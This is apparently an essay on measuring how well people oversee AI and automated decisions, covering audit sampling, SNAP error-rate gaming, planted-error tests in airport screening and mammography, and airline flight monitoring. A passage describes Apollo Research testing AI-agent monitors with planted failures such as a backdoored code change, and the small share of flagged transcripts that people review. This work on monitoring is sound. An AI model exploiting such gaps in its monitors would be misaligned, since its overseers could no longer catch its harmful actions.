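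The same article criticises organisations that respond to growing AI output by reducing the share they check, say from 10% of 1,000 decisions a week to 5% of 5,000. The new audit gives a more precise estimate of the error rate, because precision depends mainly on the number of cases checked, which has risen from 100 to 250. But it catches a smaller share of the errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the number of wrong decisions that no auditor sees rises from about 18 a week to 95. An organisation that describes its sample audit as "human review" may be confusing measuring errors with catching them.

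Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups, takes a random sample from each and weights the results by group size. In the ICO's recruitment example, the employer could sample the red, amber and green candidates separately. If most candidates were red, a simple random sample would include enough reds but might include very few greens.

An audit of joint decisions needs separate samples from at least two groups, cases where the reviewer overrode the AI and cases where the reviewer agreed with it. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 yes-or-no outputs and overrides 200. A random sample of 400 would contain only about eight overrides, too few to tell whether the reviewer overrides well. Auditing only the overrides would miss the errors the reviewer let through, as happened at Northwell.

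Suppose the auditor samples 100 overrides and 300 agreed cases, and finds that 90 of the overrides were right and three of the agreed outputs were wrong. Each audited override stands for two cases and each audited agreement for about 33, so the estimates are 180 errors fixed, 20 added and 98 missed. The estimated catch rate is 180 out of 278, or 65%.

That estimate is still rough, because three errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 2.9%. The reviewer may have missed as few as 20 errors or as many as 284, so the catch rate could be between about 39% and 90%. An organisation that wants a precise catch rate for a fairly accurate AI has to audit thousands of agreed cases or use cases with known errors.

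### When auditors disagree

These calculations assume that the auditor is right. An organisation can test how far that holds by having two auditors score the same cases separately, but the share of cases on which they agree may overstate their reliability. If each auditor fails 5% of calls at random without listening, they will still agree on 90.5% of them, because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, corrects for this and would be zero for these two auditors.

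Auditors may also see an error and not report it. Many American radiology departments use a peer review system called RADPEER, in which a radiologist reading a patient's new scan also scores a colleague's report on an earlier one. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* describes a common criticism that reviewers using RADPEER and similar systems report fewer disagreements than expected, especially serious ones. In blinded studies, where radiologists interpret the same images independently, the disagreement rate can reach 30% or more.

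Some critics blame the gap between disagreement rates in studies and in routine audits on radiologists' reluctance to criticise colleagues. But studies also tend to use scans with more abnormalities, whereas many everyday scans are normal and give radiologists little to disagree about. Researchers also ask for a wider range of findings than a typical report includes. The gap is therefore evidence of under-reporting, but it can't be used to measure how much occurs.

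Checks on trainees suggest that radiologists do report disagreements when correcting the report is part of their job. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants reviewed 993 urgent scans and found discrepancies in 14.5% of the trainees' reports, including 5.6% that would alter the patient's care. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* found a similar overall rate, 14%, in 1,250 CT scans. Consultants gave 3% of the cases the RADPEER score for clinically significant findings that the trainee should have spotted. These rates can't serve as a benchmark, because trainees presumably make more mistakes than the experienced radiologists whom RADPEER mostly covers, and it is easier to correct a junior than a peer.

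A department could test for reluctance directly by mixing some already reported scans into the normal workload, with the first report and its author's name removed. If radiologists disagreed with the original reports much more often than they do in open peer review of similar scans, the mix of cases couldn't explain the difference.

### Food assistance in the United States

Auditors have a stronger motive to find nothing wrong when their own employer pays for the errors. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food, and state agencies decide who qualifies and for how much. Applicants, caseworkers and the people who program the agencies' computers all make mistakes, so the error rate measures the whole process rather than any one person.

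Each state reviews a random sample of the households it is paying. Its reviewers interview each household again, check the evidence and work out the correct benefit. They add up the overpayments and underpayments, ignoring errors of $58 or less, and divide by the total paid. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then reviews some of the same cases and uses both sets of results to calculate the official error rate. Bauer and Schanzenbach say the USDA reviews about a third of the state's cases, while the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which runs the programme, says it is about half.

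For years, states could receive bonuses for low error rates and penalties for high ones. The USDA Office of Inspector General reported in 2015 that in all eight states it reviewed, consultants or review committees had worked to shrink or remove errors before the state reported them.

Their main method was to investigate further only when they found an error. State reviewers moved on from correct cases, but when they found an error, they looked for extra payslips or undeclared expenses that might offset it. In one case, a reviewer had found an overpayment of $164. On a consultant's advice, the state averaged the household's child support over a longer period than usual and asked about childcare costs that the caseworker had never been told of, and the recorded error fell to $84. Extra checks can be reasonable, but making them only on cases with errors biases the result, because nobody looks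 again for errors in the cases that passed.

Reported error rates fell by an average of 55% in the seven states that hired a consultant. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. The Food and Nutrition Service objected that the audit hadn't documented other possible causes, and that it rested on 80 of 8,936 cases and 60 of 3,167. The objection about shares is weak because the number of cases matters far more, though 60 and 80 are small samples. The objection about causes is stronger, because states probably hired consultants after unusually bad years, and rates would tend to fall after those anyway. But whatever the size of the effect, the consultants' contracts and written advice show what they were trying to do.

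The problem went well beyond eight states. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* reported that the Food and Nutrition Service's own investigation found biased practices at 42 of 53 agencies. Assistant Inspector General Harden told a Senate committee that nobody could have confidence in the reported error rate.

The Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million* gives the clearest account of how this worked, listing what the state agency admitted in its settlement. A consultant trained reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct and, if they couldn't, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. The reviewers objected that this was dishonest and broke federal rules, but their manager pressured and intimidated them into doing it. A sample is not random if reviewers can drop the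 cases they don't like.

Several other states settled similar claims. Florida agreed to pay $17.5 million, according to the Department of Justice, and Mississippi about $5 million, according to the Northside Sun. The consultant, Julie Osnes, and her company agreed to pay $751,571.

The inspector general recommended that the federal government consider having its own staff or an independent third party do all the reviews. A National Research Council panel had recommended federal reviews in 1987. In 2023 the USDA Food and Nutrition Service proposed more limited changes to how it and the states sample and review cases, but withdrew the proposal in January 2025, and states still review their own work first.

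Under a law passed in July 2025, most states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027, with the share depending on their error rate. A state with a rate below 6% will pay nothing. The share is 5% for rates from 6% to below 8%, 10% for rates from 8% to below 10%, and 15% for rates of 10% or more. USDA (2026) announced in June that the national rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62%.

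The samples are too small for such narrow bands. In 2023 federal reviewers examined between 155 and 428 cases per state. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that the 95% confidence interval for a typical state is about 4.4 percentage points wide, more than twice the width of a 2-point band. The national estimate is much more precise, with a margin of 0.49 points either way in the federal *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* figures for 2023. As with the call centre's 500 audited calls, the full sample is large enough to estimate the average but too small to score each member reliably. On the 2023 figures, chance alone could have decided whether California paid nothing or more than $2 billion.

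An older set of penalties, still in force, handles the uncertainty better. USDA can fine a state only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its error rate is above 105% of the national rate for two consecutive years. Some states with high error rates will avoid fines, but few will be fined because of an unlucky sample. CBS News' *Maryland wrongly paid SNAP benefits to $2M lottery winner* (2026) reports that Maryland incurred $28 million in penalties for 2022 to 2024, when its error rate fell from 35.6% to 13.6%.

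The new charge also creates some odd incentives. States with payment error rates of 13.33% or more get a temporary exemption. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) note in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* that New Jersey may owe about $100 million because it cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year. They also point out that wrongly refusing an eligible family doesn't raise the error rate. Federal rules do require a separate sample of "negative" cases, a sensible use of stratified sampling (Code of Federal Regulations, *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C*, 2023). But wrongful refusals carry no comparable penalty, so a state can reduce its bill by turning away doubtful claims.

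Congress may still change the terms. Bergh and Rosenbaum want a two-year delay for every state. Boccia and Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, urge Congress to reject that delay. Congress is also considering counting errors of $58 or less, according to Better Government Lab's *SNAP PER Cost Share Projection*. That would raise states' error rates even if caseworkers made no more mistakes than before.

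Even an honest random sample would miss some failures. Maryland's computers flagged a household with a $2 million lottery win in July 2023, but the state was still paying it benefits in February 2026. A sample of a few hundred cases would be very unlikely to include that household. State auditors found it by checking what staff had done about the computers' alerts. This is a form of risk-based sampling, and it directly tests whether people act on a system's alerts.

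### Scoring every case with AI

Software can now score all of a person's work instead of a handful of cases, and some call centres already monitor every call. Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for a contractor to use machine learning to check eligibility decisions in bulk. The state signed the contract in September, so error rates up to May 2026 can't show whether the software works. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) nevertheless uses those figures to suggest that the effort backfired, citing a rise in the state's average error rate from 14.49% to 14.61%.

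Scoring every case removes sampling error but adds the scorer's own mistakes. For the operator with 1,000 calls a month and ten serious errors, software that catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags 3% of sound calls will flag nine real errors and about 30 sound calls. The operator's apparent error rate is then 3.9% instead of 1%, and scoring another 10,000 calls won't bring it closer to the true rate.

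An employer that knows how often the software errs can correct for this:

true error rate = (share flagged − false flag rate) ÷ (share of errors caught − false flag rate).

With the figures above, this gives the right answer of 1%. But if the employer believed the false flag rate was 3.5% when it was really 3%, the estimate would fall to about 0.4%. When errors are rare, the correction is reliable only if the scorer's accuracy has been measured precisely.

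Comparisons between people can be wrong too. Suppose the software transcribes one operator's speech badly because of their accent, and wrongly flags 8% of that operator's good calls. The operator will appear to err in 8.8% of calls, while an equally good colleague will appear to err in 3.9%. A careful manager might attribute such a gap to chance with only five calls each, but with 1,000 calls each it will look conclusive.

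To measure the scorer's accuracy, people have to judge a random sample of calls before seeing the software's verdicts. The sample must include calls the software passed. If checkers find no serious errors in 300 unflagged calls, the rule of three again means that up to 1% of such calls could still contain one. That would be nearly ten missed errors per 1,000 calls, about as many as the software found. The employer also needs to run separate checks for groups of staff or customers whose calls the software may misjudge, and to repeat all the checks after every update.

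If an employer uses the same model to advise reviewers and to score them, the model will tend to mark a correct override as a mistake, since it would still give the answer the reviewer rejected. Reviewers who want good scores will learn to agree with it. Two different models that make the same errors would have much the same effect, so the audit needs ground truth from an independent source.

AI scoring is much more useful for finding errors than for grading people. A supervisor who listened to the 39 flagged calls would hear about nine serious errors, while one who listened to six random calls would hear at least one in only about 6% of months. Leaving aside how constant scoring affects the people being scored, a call centre would do well to use the flags to find customers who need a correction, and to measure the error rate from a random sample of calls, scored by people and pooled across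 the team.

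## Tests with planted errors

To estimate a catch rate, an auditor needs a collection of AI errors and a record of which ones the reviewer corrected. The number of errors needed for 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × d × (1 − d) ÷ m²,

where d is the catch rate and m is the margin of error. The answer is largest when the catch rate is 50%. In that case, an estimate accurate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 errors, and one accurate to within 5 points takes about 384.

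An AI that is wrong 2% of the time makes 96 errors in about 4,800 cases. Nobody knows in advance which cases contain the errors, so experts have to check all 4,800, which takes 800 hours at ten minutes each. Error rates around 2% are realistic. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on AI summaries of clinical records that found invented statements in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%.

An organisation that plants 96 mistakes in its reviewers' work doesn't have to search for them, because it already knows the correct answer for each. It only has to look up what the reviewers did.

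### Fake weapons in real bags

Airports do this with threat image projection (TIP). While a screener watches X-ray images of passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to one of them. Some systems can also insert an image of an entire bag that doesn't exist, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). If the screener reports the threat, the screen immediately shows that it was a fake.

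The system records whether the screener caught each fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training. The records can also reveal problems with working conditions. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of TIP data in which screeners with a heavy workload began to miss more threats after ten minutes, and the decline sped up as the shift went on.

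Judging individual screeners is harder because a knife seen edge-on in a cluttered bag is much easier to miss than a pistol lying flat in an empty one. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results per person, using a large, representative library of threats, and allowing for the difficulty of each image.

Covert tests are a tougher check, in which testers try to carry banned items through a checkpoint whose staff don't know about the test. In 2015, testers from the US Department of Homeland Security succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of 95% for baggage screeners, apparently from press coverage of these tests. But the tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of people, so the figure isn't the rate at which screeners miss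 banned items in X-ray images.

An airport could therefore do well on TIP and badly in covert tests. TIP measures whether a screener recognises a threat on the screen, but an airport can also fail a covert test because of a careless body search. Undercover testers can look for weaknesses and choose unfamiliar methods, whereas TIP draws on a fixed library that screeners may come to know. TIP also produces far more data than 70 covert attempts. Becker and colleagues point out that TIP performance data in the US are classified, so outsiders can't easily compare the two.

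An employer that uses hiring software could run both kinds of test. A planted low score would show whether the manager notices a mistake. A fictitious applicant with a poor microphone would show whether the whole process, from transcription to appeal, treats such applicants fairly.

### Why people miss rare errors

Planted targets can also change how well people search. In an artificial baggage-screening task, Jeremy Wolfe's team found that people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same problem among trained radiologists and airport screeners, whose real targets are very rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening.

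People seem to miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner and partly because they need more evidence before they report one. Many obvious remedies have failed to remove the effect, including making people wait before answering, showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, and splitting the image in two. Results on having two people search are mixed.

Wolfe's team tried seven remedies. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of cases in which targets were common and telling people whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms, so people may simply have become more willing to report a target.

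Becker and colleagues tried spreading the extra targets through the work, as TIP does. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 25 of the 250 ordinary trials. Adding either planted targets or a burst like Wolfe's helped students find more of the ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed rare. But the 50 planted targets raised the share of all trials with a target from 10% to 25%, so an office that plants one error per 100 cases should expect a much smaller benefit.

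The benefit was also mostly limited to the kind of target planted most often. In another experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and one of the two made up 80% of the planted targets. In the ordinary trials, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. Eye tracking showed that people spent more time looking at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, which may explain the difference. If an employer plants only wrong dates, its reviewers may get better at finding wrong dates but not at finding invented qualifications.

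Real-world evidence that planted errors improve detection is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted TIP detected more threats than those that hadn't. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planted errors are therefore more dependable for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it. Even the measurements may slightly overstate performance, because planting errors makes errors less rare.

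### One test for radiologists and AI

Breast screening in the UK uses a separate test instead of planting cancers in daily work. All readers, the radiologists and other specialists who interpret mammograms, must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes sets of 60 cases, issued twice a year, that mix difficult cancers with normal and benign cases. At three or four cancers per 1,000 women, a reader would need to read mammograms from 24,000 to 32,000 women to encounter 96 cancers in ordinary work.

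An AI can take the same test, because the answers are known. In 2023 Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham compared 552 readers with an AI on two of these sets, which together contained 70 breasts with cancer. The AI caught 84% of the cancers and the average reader caught 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI was clearly better at recognising breasts without cancer. When the researchers lowered the AI's threshold to match the readers, it caught 91% of the cancers and cleared 77% of the breasts without cancer, almost the same as the readers. Most of the apparent difference therefore came from how much evidence each required before flagging a cancer, not from how well they could tell cancer from healthy tissue.

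*Screening mammography performance according to breast density* compared radiologists with an AI on mammograms from routine screening and found a similar pattern.

| Setting | Cancers caught by people | Cancers caught by AI | Cancer-free cases people cleared | Cancer-free cases AI cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two PERFORMS sets | 90% | 84% | 76% | 89% |
| Routine screening | 70% | 67% | 78% | 93% |

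The two rows involve different readers and countries, so the lower catch rates in routine screening don't measure how much harder cancers are to find when they are rare. In both rows, people and AI caught similar shares of the cancers, and the AI raised fewer false alarms.

With 70 cancers, the AI's catch rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* used 600 cases from ten PERFORMS sets, which should give firmer results. Lunit, which sells AI for reading mammograms, funded it but had no part in producing the article. In Australia, *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* also gave a single test set to both 35 readers and an AI.

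This is close to the single measure for people and machines that Hardoon wants. But these studies compare people with AI and don't test oversight. To measure a joint decision, readers would have to take the test with the AI's answers on the screen, including some wrong ones.

Test scores also have to predict real work. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the test scores of 447 readers with three years of their screening results, sorting the readers into four groups by real-life performance. Readers who caught many cancers in practice had higher scores than those who caught few and raised many false alarms, but the paper's statistics imply that the four groups account for only about 4% of the variation in scores. *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated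 performance* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier regional study that found a strong correlation between test and real-life performance in cancer detection. Each reader sees few cancers, so real-life rates are noisy, which would hide part of any relationship. The test seems good enough to spot broad differences between groups of readers, but a poor basis for ranking individuals.

PERFORMS has also tested the opposite mistake, recalling healthy women. Readers had been doing this too often, so in October 2021 it offered an optional set about features that don't need further investigation. Among 317 readers who took the ordinary tests before and after this set, the recall rate fell significantly. There was no comparison group, so something else may have contributed.

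### Planting errors in AI outputs

European regulators have started to recommend similar tests for people who review AI. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, suggests recurring "mystery shopping", in which an organisation introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers notice. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular "anomaly injections" and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. The ICO's *Human review* also lists mystery shopping as an option, but describes it as giving reviewers misleading information if they disagree with the AI. Read literally, this would test whether reviewers give in under pressure rather than whether they notice errors.

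Published results from workplaces are much harder to find. The laboratory experiments on misled doctors used planted errors, but their participants knew they were in a study. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated safeguard in its field. It cites one very small test, in which ten experts accepted fabricated reports about cyber threats as genuine as often as they accepted real ones.

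Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, planted failures in records of AI agents' work to find out what automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, also from Apollo, reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. It proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and reporting the share that gets past both monitors and people. It also suggests planting flawed proposals for major decisions and counting how many the responsible staff override. Other fields have similar tests. For example, US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't.

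A test of the whole chain would reveal little about the human reviewers by itself. At Anthropic, people review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that monitors flag each week. If those 50 were chosen at random, monitors would have to flag about 192,000 planted flaws for people to see 96 of them. So the company would also have to place some planted flaws directly in the reviewers' queue. Two a week would supply enough in a year.

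### How to run a test

The planted errors have to be about as hard to find as real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first versions were so basic that the AI models found them immediately. Making good ones required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes, so that a reviewer had to notice something was missing.

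The AI's past mistakes are a good source of planted errors. An organisation can collect them from complaints, corrections and audits and recreate them in new cases. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and then making one known change. With only one change, the organisation can tell whether the reviewer found the planted error or objected to something else.

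Reviewers may still recognise planted errors as fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that some projected threat images look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible scenarios. An organisation can check for this by mixing planted errors with real ones and asking experienced staff to tell them apart. It can also compare how often reviewers catch each kind. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a plan to make this comparison with real and projected weapons.

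The number of planted errors should be known and low. Suppose ten reviewers each check 50 cases a day, or 10,000 a month in total, and the AI gets 200 of them wrong. Adding 100 planted errors is enough to estimate the team's monthly catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, and it raises the share of wrong outputs only from 2% to 3%. Reviewing the planted errors takes two days of one reviewer's time each month, plus the time to prepare them.

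A reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score if the test counted only planted errors. Experts should also check whether the reviewers' real overrides were right. The test can also include correct outputs that look suspicious, as in the PERFORMS set on unnecessary recalls.

Combining the two checks also gives an estimate of how many real errors got through:

real errors = real errors caught ÷ catch rate on planted errors.

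If the reviewers catch 60 of the 100 planted errors, and experts confirm that the reviewers also corrected 120 real ones, the AI probably made about 200 real errors, and 80 got through. Chance variation in the planted-error test alone could put the total anywhere from about 170 to 240. But if the planted errors were easier to catch than real ones, and the reviewers catch only 40% of real errors, the AI made about 300 and 180 got through.

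Planted errors should not be able to hurt anyone. A hiring test can use an invented applicant, and a medical test can use an old scan under an invented name. Hiding a bleed on a current patient's scan would be too dangerous, even for a few minutes. The software should block any decision on a planted case from taking effect, and someone outside the review team should keep a list of the cases and confirm that they are removed. If an organisation can't guarantee these safeguards, it should use a separate test like PERFORMS. Reviewers should treat every suspected error as real, because otherwise they may dismiss an actual emergency as a test.

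Some staff will object to being deceived. An organisation can remove most of the deception by telling them that tests take place, what they are for and who sees the results, without revealing which cases are planted. Knowing about the tests may also make staff more careful than usual, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that, for this reason, such tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch errors in normal work. To estimate the effect, an organisation could remind a random half of its reviewers that a batch may contain errors and compare their results with those of the other half.

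Reviewers should learn the right answer as soon as they decide, especially when they missed the error. In Becker's experiment, planted targets helped even without feedback. People who received feedback found more targets overall, but the gap was not clearly larger when planted targets were present, so the groups may have differed even without it. Giving feedback on planted errors takes little work because the organisation already knows the answers.

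Individual results should go to the reviewers themselves, not into disciplinary files. If each reviewer gets ten planted errors, about one in six of those who catch 60% in the long run would catch four or fewer by chance. Punishing reviewers for low scores would also discourage honest reporting, and the Dutch regulator warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a consultant's suggestion to share anonymous results with the whole team. The EDPS wants failures to lead to a review of the system instead of a search for scapegoats. If most reviewers miss the same error, the likely causes are the screen, the training or the workload. A reviewer who keeps doing badly over many months may need retraining or different work, as airport screeners do, but a manager should first confirm the problem with real cases.

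Planted errors can't measure how well reviewers catch mistakes that nobody has thought of. A team might catch 90% of wrong dates and invented sources while missing a new kind of bias. The organisation still needs experts to check a random sample of the cases reviewers approved. It should also follow up errors that surface later and record whether a person had reviewed the output and how long the error took to appear, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes for AI-generated research work. Each new kind of error can then go into the next round of tests.

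## Continuous monitoring of people at work

Planted errors show how a reviewer did on a few dozen cases. Hardoon proposes collecting data on people as continuously as on machines. Airlines already do something close to this, and pilots' unions help to run it. Employers in other industries have monitored staff electronically since the 1980s, with much less benefit.

### Flight data

Airliners carry a crash-resistant flight data recorder, and many also have a second recorder whose data are easier to retrieve. In the US, airlines can use these data for a voluntary safety programme called flight operational quality assurance. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how it works in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004). Some recorders store more than 2,000 measurements, such as airspeed, bank angle and rate of descent, usually once a second. PolicyRisk's *FAA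 Seeks Renewal for Flight Safety Data Sharing Program* (2026) reports 57 existing programmes and 12 new ones.

The recording is continuous, but nobody watches the pilots live. When the FAA wrote its guidance, airlines typically retrieved the data every 3 to 20 days, though some were starting to use wireless transmission. Software then searches the data for exceedances, moments when a measurement passes a limit the airline has set. It might flag every descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach, or every bank of more than 45 degrees. An airline could only count the 45-degree banks but follow up any that reach 60 degrees.

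A team that includes pilots checks whether each exceedance is real. A sensor may have failed, or the crew may have switched to a parallel runway, which makes a correct approach look badly off course. The airline can also study flights that stayed within the limits. If the average approach speed rises gradually over several months, for example, the airline can act before anyone exceeds the maximum.

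The FAA found that pooled data were more useful than detailed data from one flight for identifying the causes of systemic problems. If every type of aircraft descends steeply at one airport, the local procedures are more likely to be the cause than the pilots. The data also reflect the combined work of the crew, the autopilot and air traffic control, so they measure something close to Hardoon's whole loop.

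The software hides anything that could identify the crew. A "gatekeeper", typically a captain chosen by the pilots' union, can recover their identities for a limited time. Nobody can contact a pilot about an exceedance without the gatekeeper's agreement, and the gatekeeper is normally the one who does so.

Pilots also have some protection from punishment. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), a rule issued by the agency, bars it from using data from an approved programme in enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The rule restrains only the regulator, so pilots' protection from their employer depends on what they and the airline agree.

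The protection helps the airline learn why something happened. A recorder can show that an aircraft approached too fast, but the crew may know that a controller had asked them to keep their speed up. Pilots who expected discipline would have good reason to say as little as possible. The protection may also make it harder for an airline to deal with a careless pilot, so the airline still needs separate tests whose results can count against a pilot, such as check flights.

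### Observers in the cockpit

If one pilot makes a mistake and the other corrects it in time, the flight data may show nothing unusual. A line operations safety audit can record both the mistake and the correction, because a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and notes the problems the crew faced, the errors they made and how they handled them.

*Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) traces these audits to 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots used their teamwork training on real flights. The biggest worry was that pilots would behave differently in front of an observer. The FAA's later guidance, *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), warns that pilots who feel spied on may give an "angel" performance.

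The audits therefore have strict safeguards. Observers record no names, dates or flight numbers. Any crew can refuse an observer, and the airline should suspend the audit if many do. Management and the union each list people they would accept as observers, and they invite only those on both lists. By 2003, after more than 2,200 observed flights, the organisers knew of no pilot who had faced discipline because of an observation.

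| | Flight data | Observed flights |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | What the aircraft did | What the crew did, including errors they corrected |
| Coverage | Potentially every flight by an equipped aircraft | At least 50 flights per fleet, ideally every three years |
| Who can identify the crew | The gatekeeper, for a limited time | The observer, who writes down no names |
| Main weakness | Often can't explain why something happened | Misses rare events, and crews may be on their best behaviour |

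Writing up one observed flight often takes three or four hours. With 50 flights, the estimate for an error that 10% of crews make has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough for the decision the FAA has in mind. If 5% of crews make a particular error, those crews may need help, but if 50% do, the procedure itself is probably at fault.

### Whether flying gets safer

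The Flight Safety Foundation helped set up a flight data programme for companies that operate business aircraft. One of the programme's main measures is the share of unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is, for example, too fast or poorly lined up shortly before landing. The Foundation reports that this share fell from 12.8% in 2006 to 4.5% in 2009.

That is a large drop, but more operators joined during those years. If the newcomers were already more careful, the average would have improved without anyone changing how they flew. There was also no comparison group of unmonitored operators. The rate was lower still in 2011, yet the Flight Safety Foundation remained concerned that crews were not abandoning unstable approaches and trying again. Monitoring may have made unstable approaches less common without improving how pilots responded to them.

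According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the data showed that unstable approaches were 20 times more likely in visual conditions than in instrument conditions. Operators would have missed this pattern if they had ranked pilots, and they can address it through training and procedures for everyone.

Continental Airlines reported an even larger improvement, based on observed flights. After its 1996 audit, it made several changes, including training every pilot in managing errors. Its 2000 audit found 70% fewer approaches that failed the airline's stability criteria. Klinect and colleagues, who developed the audit, quote this figure from the manager of the airline's human factors training. Pilots may also have known better by the second audit what the observers were looking for.

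These results are encouraging, but without a controlled comparison they can't show how much of the improvement came from monitoring. If monitoring did help, the changes airlines made in response probably mattered a great deal.

### Monitoring in other workplaces

Ravid, White and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring increased stress whatever form it took, although workers viewed it more favourably when it was transparent and less invasive.

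*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) reached similar conclusions from 70 samples. The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), which makes a large average benefit unlikely. The correlation with stress was 0.11. If half of a workforce were monitored, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time. The two analyses draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

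*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version with 73 samples, gives more detail on which features matter.

| Feature of the monitoring | Outcome | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated purpose | Task performance | −0.05 (may be chance) | Ravid and colleagues (2020) |
| Safety or administrative purpose | Task performance | 0.20 | Ravid and colleagues (2020) |
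| More invasive | Performance overall | −0.22 | Ravid and colleagues (2020) |
| More transparent | Attitudes to work | 0.24 | Ravid and colleagues (2020) |
| More control for workers | Attitudes to work | 0.24 | Ravid and colleagues (2020) |
| With performance targets | Job satisfaction | −0.25 (−0.08 without) | Siegel and colleagues |
| With feedback | Stress | 0.27 (−0.02 without) | Siegel and colleagues |

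The results for purpose fit the airlines' experience, but they are tentative. The 2020 version also found a small positive link between monitoring and task performance overall, but the larger analysis two years later found no evidence of a benefit. There were too few studies to test whether transparency reduces stress or improves task performance. An employer that explains its monitoring can therefore expect less resentment, but shouldn't assume that people will work better.

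The result for feedback is surprising because people often need feedback to learn. But these comparisons use different studies, and the workplaces that gave feedback may have been more stressful to begin with. Constant reminders about speed may also affect people differently from learning the right answer to a case they got wrong.

Most of the field studies can't establish cause and effect. Siegel and colleagues found slightly more misconduct among monitored workers, which could mean that monitoring causes resentment or that employers monitor places where misconduct is common. Laboratory studies avoid this problem but may last only minutes; in one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Monitoring had no link with stress in laboratory studies, but the two had a correlation of 0.16 in field studies. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, so they provide little evidence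 about software that assesses every call.

Some studies are more favourable. *The Invisible Eye?* found that call centre staff whose employers assessed them at shorter intervals had better call quality. *The power of precision*, by Deng, Lu and colleagues, found that algorithmic monitoring in conventional jobs could make employees see their organisation as fairer. But NL Times reports a Dutch survey of 60,000 employees in which the 28% who felt more controlled because of new technology reported more mental strain and lower productivity. Struggling employees may notice the control more, so the survey doesn't show that monitoring made them less productive.

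Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that Cornelius König, one of the researchers on the 70-sample analysis, reviewed the field again in 2025 and still found little sign of better performance. König thinks people may try harder at first but then get used to being watched. Police body cameras, for example, don't seem to change behaviour much in the long run.

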